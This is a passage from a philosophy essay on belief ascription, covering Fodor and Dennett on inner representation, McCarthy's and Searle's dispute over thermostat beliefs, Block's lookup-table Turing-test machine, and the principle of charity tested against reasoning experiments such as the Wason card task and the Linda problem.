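Fodor justified treating the queen as an exception by analogy with chemistry. Most of what people call water, including the water in the Charles River, isn't pure H₂O. Chemists nevertheless vindicate the everyday notion, because it is true of the core cases and they can explain how the rest differ. Fodor held that the core cases of belief and desire are those that occur as episodes in mental processes, and he counted the program's attitude to its queen as derivative.

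He also had to allow for the opposite case, in which inner representations match no attitude. For example, he imagined a little man in the head who, when you decide to tie your shoes, takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* and rings the foreman in charge of grasping laces. The foreman's workers search the input from the eyes for signs of a shoelace and send orders to the fingers. You know how to tie your shoes, but it would be odd to say that you believe everything in the foreman's orders.

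The appeal to core cases works for chemists because they can tell whether a sample is pure without first asking whether it supports their theory. Fodor accepted that he needed something similar, and he staked his theory on it. If a thought really is an episode in a mental process and no formula expresses it, he wrote, the theory "is simply false". We can check this in a chess program by reading the code, but it is much harder to check in people. When someone reasons aloud to a conclusion, we have some evidence that particular thoughts occurred in a particular order. When someone reaches for an umbrella, we have very little, and we might be tempted to count a belief as an episode only after finding the formula. The theory would then be safe from counterexamples only because we had refused to count any thought without a formula as an episode.

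Fodor's answer also raises a problem that he did not discuss in the chapter, because his theory was supposed to cover desires as well as beliefs. The nearest thing to a desire in the move-counter is the third step, "play the move with the highest count", and by Fodor's own argument an engineer may wire that in. The machine would then pursue a goal that nothing in it represents. Human wants may be different, because people must be able to think about their wants to compare them, argue about them and give them up. That seems right for the wish to stay dry on the way to work, but it is less obvious for hunger or the avoidance of pain.

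### Explicit, implicit, potentially explicit, tacit

Much of this argument turns on the word "represent", and Dennett tried to sort out its uses in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), which he reprinted in *The Intentional Stance*. He distinguished four ways in which a system can have a piece of information:

1. *Explicit*: the system contains a physical item, such as a formula or a map, that has a meaning in some code, and a mechanism that can read it.
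2. *Implicit*: the information follows logically from something that is explicit in the system.
3. *Potentially explicit*: the system is able to produce an explicit version of the information.
4. *Tacit*: the information shows only in how the system works, as a kind of know-how.

Dennett distinguished implicit from potentially explicit information, which people tend to confuse. He imagined a machine that stores Euclid's axioms and generates theorems from them. All the theorems are implicit in the machine from the start, because the axioms imply them, but a finite machine will only ever generate some of them, so only those are potentially explicit. A pocket calculator can display the answer to six times seven, so that truth is potentially explicit in it, but not implicit, because the calculator stores no truths of arithmetic that imply the answer.

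Suppose the move-counter does store the rules of chess as formulas. The position on the board is then explicit. The fact that a black knight could attack a queen on g4 is implicit, since it follows from the position and the rules, but it is not potentially explicit, because the program never looks at Black's replies. The program's preference for getting its queen out early is tacit.

Dennett's larger claim was that explicit representation depends on tacit know-how. A formula does nothing on its own and carries information only for a system that can already use it, as Carroll's tortoise story also shows. Dennett also thought that a system could represent something tacitly for only part of the time. An automatic lift might have one program for working days and another for nights and weekends. While the first program is running, the lift behaves appropriately for a working day, though nothing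 inside it means "working day".

M. P. Smith objected in 1988, in a commentary on *The Intentional Stance*, that Dennett's notion of the tacit was ambiguous. In one sense, a thing can "represent" without containing any representations. A computer's arithmetic circuits behave as the laws of arithmetic require, but they no more contain representations of those laws than a paper aeroplane contains representations of the laws of aerodynamics. If Dennett meant only this, Smith argued, he had left out a kind of representation familiar to every programmer. Computer scientists distinguish *declarative* representations, which are facts in a database, from *procedural* ones, which are the rules that act on the database. A programmer can point to a rule in the code, but the rule is not in the database and the program cannot derive it from what is there, so it is not explicit, implicit or potentially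 explicit in Dennett's senses. Copying the rule into the database has no effect until some other rule acts on the copy.

Smith seems to be right about the omission. The instruction to play the move with the highest count is procedural, and a programmer can find it and replace it. Nobody can do this with the program's preference for an early queen, because no part of the code is responsible for it alone. Fodor's reply treats both the instruction and the preference as rules that need not be explicit. But a separate procedural rule has some of what Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought folk psychology requires of a belief. It is a distinct item that someone can add or remove, and it helps to cause what the system does. So some of our ascriptions could correspond to separate inner causes even if these causes are not sentences on which the mind operates. Neither Fodor's theory nor Dennett's comparison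 with centres of gravity describes this possibility very well.

### What makes the designer's remark true

Dennett thought Fodor had confused the question of what it takes for someone to believe something with the question of what goes on inside them that produces their behaviour. In the 1977 review Dennett explained the difference, which he credited to Ryle, with the story of a man who thinks his monthly bank statement is a record of banknotes moving between labelled boxes in a vault. When the man hears that he has an overdraft, he proposes a theory of anti-dollars. What physically happens at the bank can be described, but no anti-dollars make it true that he is overdrawn.

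The comparison leaves Fodor more room to reply than Dennett perhaps intended. No box at the bank holds minus forty dollars, but the bank keeps records, and a clerk who reads them will refuse the man's cheque. An overdraft would be hard to make sense of at a bank that kept no records. Fodor could say that he was looking for the mind's equivalent of those records, not of the cash.

Dennett did not object to looking for inner representations. "If our brains were as homogeneous as jelly we could not think", he wrote. But, as he would again in *True Believers*, he refused to infer inner formulas from the success of our ascriptions. He supposed that hamsters might make decisions as good Bayesians would, and he rejected outright the idea that we would have to find formulas of a Bayesian calculus in their brains. Fodor's later position makes this case less extreme than it looks, because he could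 agree that evolution had wired the rule into the hamster and still insist that the hamster must represent whatever the rule operates on, such as the probability of food on the left.

*The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* goes further than Dennett's example requires. Bogdan argues that when a person or an animal appears to deliberate and choose, we count it as a thinker without knowing or caring how it does so. If he is right, reading the chess program's code would explain why its queen comes out, but the absence of a formula would not show that the designer had said anything false.

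### Zebras without overcoats

Another of Dennett's examples concerns beliefs that have not yet had any effect. You have presumably believed for years that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, though the thought had probably never occurred to you until now. You were not born believing it, so you must have acquired the belief, by about age fifteen in Dennett's estimate. But it is hard to believe that you once formed the hypothesis and confirmed it, even unconsciously, or that you worked it out from other things you knew about zebras. There is no obvious limit to the number of beliefs like this.

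In *The Persistence of the Attitudes* Fodor treated such beliefs as dispositions. In his view, a belief requires a formula only when someone is using it, and otherwise requires just a disposition to produce one. He suggested that a person's dispositional beliefs might be whatever follows from the thoughts they have actually had, by principles of inference that they explicitly accept. He did not mind if the boundary was vague.

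In Dennett's terms, though, Fodor offered two different accounts. The first concerns implicit beliefs, which follow from a person's thoughts, and the second concerns potentially explicit ones, which the person is disposed to produce. On the first account, anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic and the usual rules of inference believes every theorem that can be derived from them. This account may also leave out the belief about zebras. That belief could be inferred from "Animals don't wear clothes", but some dogs wear coats, so the conclusion is at best a sensible guess. The second account also counts too much as belief. If you ask a woman whether three times seventeen is fifty-one, she will work it out and agree, but we would hesitate to say that she believed it before you asked.

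Beliefs of this sort would not be a problem for Fodor if they never caused anything, and he held that merely dispositional attitudes do not. But suppose the woman opens a picture book, sees a zebra in an overcoat and laughs. We would naturally explain her surprise by saying that she knew zebras don't wear overcoats. If Fodor's principle is correct, either her brain produced that formula as she turned the page, or the belief was not the cause. Perhaps the cause was a stored description of what zebras look like, which the picture failed to match. That seems more likely, and it is a good causal explanation that involves an inner representation, but not a representation of what we said she believed.

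This is a harder case for Fodor than the chess program, because it concerns an ordinary belief in an ordinary person. It does not refute him, since he can say that our explanation was loose and that stricter cases fit his theory. But he then needs those cases to be reasonably common. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, asked where Fodor would place someone who believed in inner states with both content and causal powers, but thought them too unlike beliefs to vindicate common sense.

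Dennett himself compared beliefs to genes. Biologists had learned a great deal by treating Mendel's genes as real items spelled out in DNA, and he thought Fodor's realism worth trying in the same spirit. But biologists went on to find mismatches that might be serious enough to show that there are no genes in the classical sense, whereas chemists have never had to wonder whether water exists. Whether belief is more like genes or water depends on how many everyday explanations are like the one about the zebra, and neither Fodor nor Dennett had a way to count them.

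## Thermostats, lookup tables and who counts as a believer

On Dennett's definition, a system has whatever beliefs the most predictive interpretation ascribes to it, even if its internal states don't correspond to those beliefs one by one. Some critics objected that this counts far too many things as believers, including thermostats. Others objected that a system could be perfectly predictable as a rational agent and still have no beliefs, because of how it produced its behaviour.

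### Does a thermostat believe anything?

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was a bolder ally of Dennett. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considered a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree warmer than the setting and on when it is a degree colder. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it does not believe that it believes anything.

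McCarthy's method was to list, for each state a machine can be in, the sentences it counts as believing, and then to judge the list as a whole. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, should come from observation or follow from earlier beliefs, and should lead to behaviour that makes sense given the machine's goals. He preferred the shortest list that explains the behaviour, so he ascribed no beliefs to a stone, which does nothing that needs explaining. Because the machine need not contain any of the sentences, McCarthy could apply the method to dogs and corporations as well as to thermostats.

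McCarthy chose the thermostat partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy to talk of machines having beliefs, and he admitted that nobody needs such talk to understand thermostats. But he saw some use in it. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the same three beliefs fit all of them. Talk of belief can also help someone look for a fault. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was too cold there or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; the system had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

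The philosopher John Searle thought that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs had refuted itself. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked the idea that running the right program is enough for having a mind. In his main argument, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols, but understands none of it. Some people replied that the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. Searle answered that by this reasoning stomachs would understand things too, and he cited McCarthy's thermostat as a sign of where such thinking leads. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. If thermostats did have beliefs, he argued, then "the mind is everywhere", and the theory could not explain what distinguishes minds from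 livers.

Searle asked his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for a thermostat, a hunk of metal on the wall, to have real beliefs. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He thought people speak metaphorically when they say a thermostat perceives a change in temperature, and that the metaphor comes naturally because we make such devices to serve our own purposes.

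McCarthy called this a misunderstanding in a draft reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). Searle had included telephones and light switches among the supposed believers, but McCarthy would ascribe beliefs only where they are the best way to express what somebody knows about a system. For example, we can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will trick it into believing that the room is overheated, so that it switches the furnace off. The child understands this at once, and the prediction is correct.

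Searle said that he was asserting his premise without argument, so a reader with no firm opinion about thermostats need not accept it. But he was right that McCarthy did not mean the ascription as a metaphor. McCarthy held that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His defence has to be that the thermostat has beliefs of the same sort as ours, but very few of them. He therefore wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. A creature might need a rich mental life to be superstitious but not to have three beliefs.

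McCarthy liked to compare the thermostat to the smallest numbers. We don't need a number system to deal with a single object, but we still count 1 as a number. He also used the comparison against Dennett in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), notes he made before Dennett published "True Believers". He thought Dennett required too complete a set of beliefs and desires, perhaps because Dennett was trying to persuade behaviourists that the whole approach was worthwhile. To McCarthy, this was like starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers make sense. Calling a thermostat intentional was like admitting 1, or maybe 2. He was not sure that anything with beliefs must also have goals.

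The comparison is helpful but assumes a good deal. Mathematicians count 1 as a number because the laws of arithmetic that hold for 2 and 3 also hold for 1, but much of what we know about beliefs does not apply to the thermostat. As McCarthy noted, it does no reasoning, so it never combines two beliefs to reach a third.

### The thermostat that knows about Winnipeg

Dennett's *True Believers* first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, "going along with the gag", and then takes back most of their content, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the amount of water in a tank if connected to a float and a pump, or the speed of a train with other attachments. From the mechanism alone, we can say only that the device can "believe" that some A is too F or too G, and that it should do K if it wants A to be more F. We say that its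 belief is about a particular boiler because somebody connected it to that boiler.

Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognize people huddled up and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its inner states more causes and more effects, and makes the device harder to use for anything else, so that nobody could now attach it to a train to control the speed. Fewer interpretations of its states fit, until in practice, though never in principle, only one is left. At that point we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

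Dennett says there is "no magic moment" on this path, so he could answer Searle that minds differ from thermostats in degree, but by so much that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a person works inside. The size of that difference explains why ascribing beliefs to a thermostat sounds silly, without making the ascription simply false. However, the argument is mainly about content, or how a state comes to be about heat rather than water or speed. Searle could accept it and still ask why a state that is definitely about heat should count as a belief.

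### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett considered himself an ally of Dennett but thought Dennett should not have counted thermostats as believers. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why we should mention beliefs at all, since chemistry could in principle explain each thing an animal does, and its principles are wider and more precise than those of folk psychology. Dennett sometimes answered that we often don't know the chemistry, and he often wrote as if we needed no justification because we may look at things however we like. Bennett preferred a third answer, which he found in Dennett's work but never as official doctrine. Explanations by belief and desire group together episodes that a chemical explanation would leave unconnected. Bennett's *unity condition* is that we may ascribe beliefs only where doing so groups episodes in this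 way.

A thermostat fails the condition. It closes the switch when, and only when, the temperature falls below the setting. That one mechanical description covers every episode, so we group nothing further by adding that the thermostat wanted the room to be warmer. Some animals would fail too. Bennett imagines one that waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. A single stimulus and a single kind of movement cover all the facts, so we again group nothing further by saying that the animal thinks there is food nearby.

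A fox may dig when it smells a burrow, lie in wait when it hears rustling and climb a wall when it sees hens. The smell, the sound and the sight have nothing in common as stimuli, nor do the responses as movements. But on each occasion the fox can do something that will bring it food, and each movement is a way of getting it. We can't describe what the members of either group share without mentioning food. On Bennett's account, this entitles us to say that the fox wants food and thinks that digging will get it. The ascription also lets us predict that the fox will go after the hens, even when we have no idea how.

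Animals also make mistakes, and an animal that snaps at a scrap of bark could not have caught a fly. Bennett therefore requires only that the situation resemble one in which the animal could get food, as far as an animal with those senses can tell. He uses the same reasoning to decide which content to ascribe. Suppose a monkey gives an alarm call when there is a leopard nearby. If all its calls were likely to send its companions up trees, we could say that it just wants them to climb. To show that it wants them to believe there is a leopard, we would need calls made when its companions could use that information in other ways.

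McCarthy's three beliefs apply to thermostats of every design, unlike a description of any one mechanism, but so does "it closes a switch when the temperature drops below the setting," which does not mention beliefs. Dennett's improved thermostat does seem to qualify as a believer. It can learn that the room is cold from a thermometer, a shivering guest or a remark, and can respond by lighting the boiler or ordering fuel. Bennett agreed with Dennett that this is a matter of degree, but pointed out that a thing can still be too low on the scale to count.

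The unity condition seems a good answer to the complaint that Dennett's definition counts too many things as believers. But it constrains only patterns of behaviour, so it doesn't answer critics who thought that a believer must also produce its behaviour in the right sort of way.

### A stored reply to every remark

The philosopher Ned Block invented a machine to make this second complaint vivid. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, designed it to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of sequences of sentences in that time. A very large team of programmers, with a very large grant, lists all the sequences that make up conversations in which one party's remarks are sensible. To keep these remarks in character, the programmers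 might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

The machine continues like this until the hour is up, with a sensible reply to whatever the judge types. The best way to predict its replies would be to ask what Aunt Bertha believes and wants. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of it. McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon had briefly raised this kind of difficulty for Turing's test in 1956, but Block developed it so thoroughly that philosophers nicknamed the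 machine "Blockhead".

Block was arguing for *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the inner processing that produces it. A standard objection to defining mental states by behaviour was that people can pretend, for example by acting as if they are in pain when they are not. This objection seemed not to apply to intelligence, because it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block meant his machine to be a counterexample, something that behaves exactly as if it were intelligent but is not. By "intelligence" he meant the possession of thought or reason, so if he is right about the machine, it presumably has no beliefs either.

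Block allowed that a thinker could work very differently from us. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, he argued, it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent just because their minds processed information very differently from ours. He ruled out only certain ways of producing behaviour. He compared his lookup-table machine to Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Jones does this by playing each one's moves against the other, so the games don't show that he is a genius.

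Dennett's treatment of the thermostat suggests the reply that Block's machine has contact with the world only through typed sentences, so nothing connects its remarks about Aunt Bertha's garden with a garden. But Block extended the example to robots whose eyes work like film cameras, delivering a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such series are possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a sensible movement for each.

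Christopher Peacocke described a similar case in *Sense and Content* (1983). A human body has radio equipment in place of a brain, and a computer on Mars receives the signals from its senses and controls its movements. The computer holds a vast but finite list of what a typical human being would do, given each past history and present stimulation. This puppet would walk, shop and chat like anyone else, and the intentional stance would work as well on it as on a neighbour. We may doubt that it has beliefs, but the distance from Mars can't be the reason. In *Brainstorms* Dennett had told a story in which surgeons keep his brain in a vat and connect it by radio to his body, and we would hardly conclude that he no longer believes anything. The puppet's case is different because no thinking is going on at either end. If a Martian were working out each response, somebody would have beliefs, though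 it still wouldn't be obvious that the puppet did.

### How large would the table be?

Block gave a rough estimate of the number of possible hour-long conversations. The psychologist George Miller had calculated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

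Block pointed out that a machine could save a great deal of space by storing a tree, with a branch for each thing the judge might say and a single reply to each. If the judge and the machine take turns, the judge makes 50 remarks. There are 10¹⁵ⁿ possible series of n remarks, and the machine needs a reply to each, so the full tree holds about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. By the judge's sixth remark, less than seven minutes into the hour, the machine already needs 10⁹⁰ replies, more than one for every atom. Even if the judge had to choose every remark from a list of a million, the tree would pass the number of atoms at the fourteenth remark. A real judge could also type nonsense, which would make the tree much larger.

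### Dennett's replies

Dennett raised this difficulty when he responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. One could therefore amend the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever comes without such an explosion. Dennett told Block that he accepted this version. He later argued from physics that the lookup table is not a serious possibility, because it would be larger than the visible universe and the machine would have to consult it much faster than light.

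Descartes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, held that a machine would need a particular arrangement of its organs for each particular action. He thought it "for all practical purposes impossible" for a machine to have enough organs to act in all the situations of life as our reason makes us act. In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber introduced a paper whose title is its conclusion: "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

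Block answered that his machine only had to be logically possible, because behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is. He added that physics might not rule the machine out. If matter were infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head. Even if the laws of physics do exclude it, he argued, they are not laws of psychology, and a world with different physics could contain people with minds just like ours.

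Block also objected to the amendment, because requiring a system to avoid exponential search puts a condition on its inner processing, which is what psychologism requires. The condition is also ambiguous. Perhaps human brains only postpone the combinatorial explosion long enough for practical purposes, in which case a strict condition would exclude us. If postponing it is enough, Block thought that some variant of his machine might qualify, such as one with a modest number of stored trees and some conversational tricks. This seems optimistic, since a pure table covering more than a few minutes of conversation would need more atoms than exist, and a determined judge would probably see through the tricks.

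Block had a better example against the amended definition. He imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the results to make a robot act as you would. It solves the same equations over and over, so the amount of computation need not grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block said this computer is arguably not intelligent either, since it only calculates trajectories in order to mimic you. But he admitted that he had not fully argued for this, and the intuition that the machine lacks intelligence is much weaker here. Its calculations include something corresponding to each step of your thinking, and many people would say that it thinks.

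Dennett's replies do not meet the objection in principle. He had said that being predictable as a rational agent is all there is to being a believer, and that claim has to hold in imaginary cases too. It would be awkward for him to rule such cases out, because his own argument relied on Martians who calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street, and they are no more physically possible than Block's table. McCarthy's approach would allow a different reply. In his draft *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, McCarthy (1989) remarked that "the hard cases in which philosophers delight make bad theories", because concepts such as belief are only approximate. Perhaps the everyday concept does not settle whether a table larger than the universe has beliefs. But then Dennett could not claim to have said what having a belief amounts to in every possible case.

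Dennett's replies do support a more modest claim. In a universe like ours, anything that responds sensibly to an unlimited range of situations must work out its responses efficiently, so its behaviour is excellent evidence about what is inside it. That evidence is enough to decide whether a neighbour or a fox has beliefs. Dennett had already said something like this in *True Believers*, where he held that his apparently shallow criterion "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". Critics still had some reason to call him a behaviourist, and as late as 1994, in *Get Real*, he was replying to a paper entitled "Dennett's Logical Behaviorism". If he accepts the amended definition, the label no longer quite fits, because the definition now mentions how a system works. Accepting it concedes very little to Fodor, since a brain could avoid storing a reply to every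 remark without containing any sentences.

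## Whether ascribing beliefs assumes rationality

Dennett's definition seemed to include thermostats, and it also threatened to exclude people. Someone who takes the intentional stance asks what a system *ought* to believe, want and do. But people forget things, make mistakes in arithmetic and want what is bad for them. If they reason badly in regular ways, either the stance should fail to predict what they do or it depends less on rationality than Dennett supposed.

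### The principle of charity

Dennett argued in 1971 that ascribing beliefs to something doesn't let us predict what it will do unless we also assume that it believes what follows from them. If we don't assume that a woman who sees a dark sky will put her beliefs about rain and umbrellas together, we can't rule out her leaving her umbrella behind or doing something even less sensible.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson reached a similar view by thinking about speech. He imagined an interpreter who must work out from scratch what the speakers of an unknown language mean and believe. This is difficult because whether people accept a sentence depends on both what it means and what they believe. Davidson's example involves two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in the position of a small second mast. If a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "yawl", your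 friend may have misjudged the boat, or may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably conclude that the two of you use the word differently.

Davidson's interpreter can get started only by assuming that the speakers' beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this assumption the *principle of charity*. Davidson thought the interpreter could not drop it later, because a translation that made the speakers wrong about nearly everything would give the interpreter a reason to reject the translation. But he allowed for mistakes, and even irrationality, as long as the speakers' other beliefs mostly made sense. This requires less of speakers than believing everything that follows from their beliefs.

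### The astronaut and the safety engineer

In his 1981 paper on Dennett, Stich applied the stronger requirement literally to everyday explanations of mistakes. Suppose an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends the spacecraft into a spin. We might say that the computer was down and he made a slip in working out the setting by hand, or that he could see a nearby asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. Such explanations are common, but neither makes sense if the astronaut believes everything that follows from his beliefs. Desires raise the same problem. A man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives may still want the chocolate bar at the checkout. Stich added that if we replaced the everyday notion of belief with Dennett's, we would have to call the whole psychology of reasoning errors incoherent.

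Stich found two lines of defence in Dennett's writings and thought Dennett moved between them. On the "hard line", we can't coherently describe an irrational person in terms of beliefs, so when rationality breaks down we have to turn to the design stance or the physical stance. Stich replied with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him the wrong change. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat Stich out of two cents.

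He did agree that some failures of reasoning are too strange to accept. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to halt an operation that leads to an explosion. His data entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognized as a danger sign, but nobody could have known that the data entailed it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. We readily accept that Oscar believed the data and not the equation. Otto, a junior employee, has memorized the instruction to evacuate the building if the red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. If he says that he remembered the instruction and saw the light but never thought to order an evacuation, we look for a hidden motive or doubt that he remembered. The difference is that we can imagine ourselves making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

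Dennett had also appealed to evolution, which he expected to favour creatures with mostly true beliefs. Stich objected that evolution favours useful beliefs, and false beliefs can be useful. An animal with plenty of other things to eat does well to avoid everything that resembles a food that once made it ill, even though most of the foods it avoids are harmless. And even if evolution did favour true beliefs, it might produce them through shortcuts in reasoning that work in the creature's usual surroundings but are logically invalid.

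On the "soft line", psychologists start with the ideal and then describe imperfect agents with particular limits of memory or reasoning. Dennett had doubts about this approach, and in 1971 he compared it to adding a rule to chess under which a game is legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves. Stich preferred the soft line to the hard line, but he saw no need to start from the ideal, because he doubted that there was one. He thought we hardly know what it means to ask whether Descartes ought to have believed his own mistaken theory that vortices carry the planets round, or whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly to its right or only that there is food there.

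### Linda and the four cards

By 1981 psychologists had collected many errors that large numbers of people make in the same way. Peter Wason, a British psychologist, had devised the best-known reasoning problem in the 1960s. The experimenter lays out four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. The participant must say which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the answer is E and 7. The 4 is irrelevant, since the rule allows a consonant to have an even number behind it. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled four experiments of this kind, with 128 participants in all, and reported these choices:

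| Cards chosen | Participants |
|---|---|
| Vowel and even number | 59 |
| Vowel only | 42 |
| Vowel, even number and odd number | 9 |
| Vowel and odd number (correct) | 5 |
| Any other choice | 13 |

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Linda problem. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose it.

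Anyone who predicted the card choices by assuming perfect rationality would have been right about 5 people out of 128. Yet the answers aren't random, and a few beliefs and habits of thought account for most of them. For example, a student thinks Linda sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller, and judges by the resemblance. This describes an error in terms of belief, and we understand it easily, as Stich said we do.

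#### What did the participants understand?

Defenders of human reason answered that the students might have been solving a different problem. Someone who hears "Linda is a bank teller" next to the longer option may take it to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated this objection. When they changed the option to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement, 57 percent still ranked the longer option higher. When they asked which statement people would rather bet on, 56 percent chose the longer one. Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain some of the answers but not most.

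Others, including the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, pointed out that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that people do better when the question is about numbers of people. Tversky and Kahneman had seen a similar effect when they asked about men in a health survey. Asked for percentages, 65 percent of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Only 25 percent made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men fit each description. In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and found that asking about numbers did not reliably remove the error. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated that work in 2021 with 1,032 participants. They found the error again for Linda but not for James, another invented character, so the error depends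 a good deal on the story.

People's answers to the card problem also depend on its content. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked 40 students in Florida to check whether people in a bar were obeying the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. About three-quarters correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the underage person. But looking for people who break a rule is arguably a different task from finding out whether a rule is true.

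Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater went further in 1994, arguing that the usual choice on the original problem is sensible if people treat it as an ordinary question about cause and effect. To find out whether a rare mushroom causes a rare rash, a doctor would examine people who had eaten the mushroom and people with the rash. The doctor would learn little from people without the rash, since almost none of them would have eaten the mushroom. On this view, participants applied a good everyday strategy to an unusual problem. But the instructions mentioned only four cards, so using that strategy was still a mistake. In 2018 Marco Ragni and colleagues analysed 228 experiments on the card problem and concluded that people tend to choose cards that fit the rule unless the content or instructions prompt them to look for counterexamples.

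Researchers in these disputes applied the principle of charity when they proposed that participants understood "and" or "probable" in another way, since they were looking for an interpretation on which the participants made sense. But they treated these charitable readings as hypotheses to test, and some failed. Davidson could accept this, because each test relies on the participants' understanding the instructions, wanting to answer correctly and knowing what a bank teller is. We can attribute an error to someone only if we also credit them with a great deal of sense. The experiments therefore don't refute Davidson's form of charity, though they count against the idea that believers accept whatever follows from their beliefs.

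### What did the boy at the lemonade stand believe?

Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, answered Stich that he used "rationality" as a general term of approval for good thinking, and had never meant perfect consistency or believing all the consequences of one's beliefs. He did not want to tie the word to any existing theory, such as logic or decision theory. This protects him from many of Stich's examples, but makes the assumption of rationality much vaguer and so harder to use for prediction in disputed cases.

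Dennett's more interesting reply was to fill in the story of the boy. A glass of lemonade costs 12 cents. The customer hands over a quarter, and the boy gives back a dime and a penny, which is 11 cents instead of 13. If we point this out, we expect him to be surprised, because he thinks he gave the right change, and to blush, because he doesn't want to cheat anyone. These ascriptions work well. But presumably he also believes that a dime is 10 cents and a penny 1 cent, that he handed over one of each, that 25 minus 12 is 13, and that 11 is not 13. It is hard to see how he could believe all that and also believe that he gave the right change. Dennett thought that no set of beliefs would exactly fit the boy at the moment of his mistake, and that we could explain the slip itself only from the design stance, as a fact about how his brain works.

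Stich could answer that several definite stories are possible. The boy might have worked out 13 correctly and then picked up the wrong coins without looking, in which case he didn't believe that he was handing over a dime and a penny. Or he might have subtracted wrongly, in which case he believed for a moment that 25 minus 12 is 11. These stories differ about what happened in his head, and each gives him a coherent set of beliefs. Dennett needs cases in which none of the stories is right. There probably are some, since a boy chatting to a customer may hand over coins without forming any view about their total. But it is hard to find out by asking him, because he will redo the sum and tell us the new answer.

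### Projecting instead of idealizing

Stich held that we ascribe beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves, which elaborates a remark of Quine's about projecting ourselves into a speaker's state of mind. Because the standard is our own psychology, including its faults, Stich's rule explains why we accept Oscar's failure but not Otto's. Stich thought we have trouble ascribing beliefs to people who seem insane because they differ so much from us, whereas Dennett thought it was because they fall so far short of ideal rationality.

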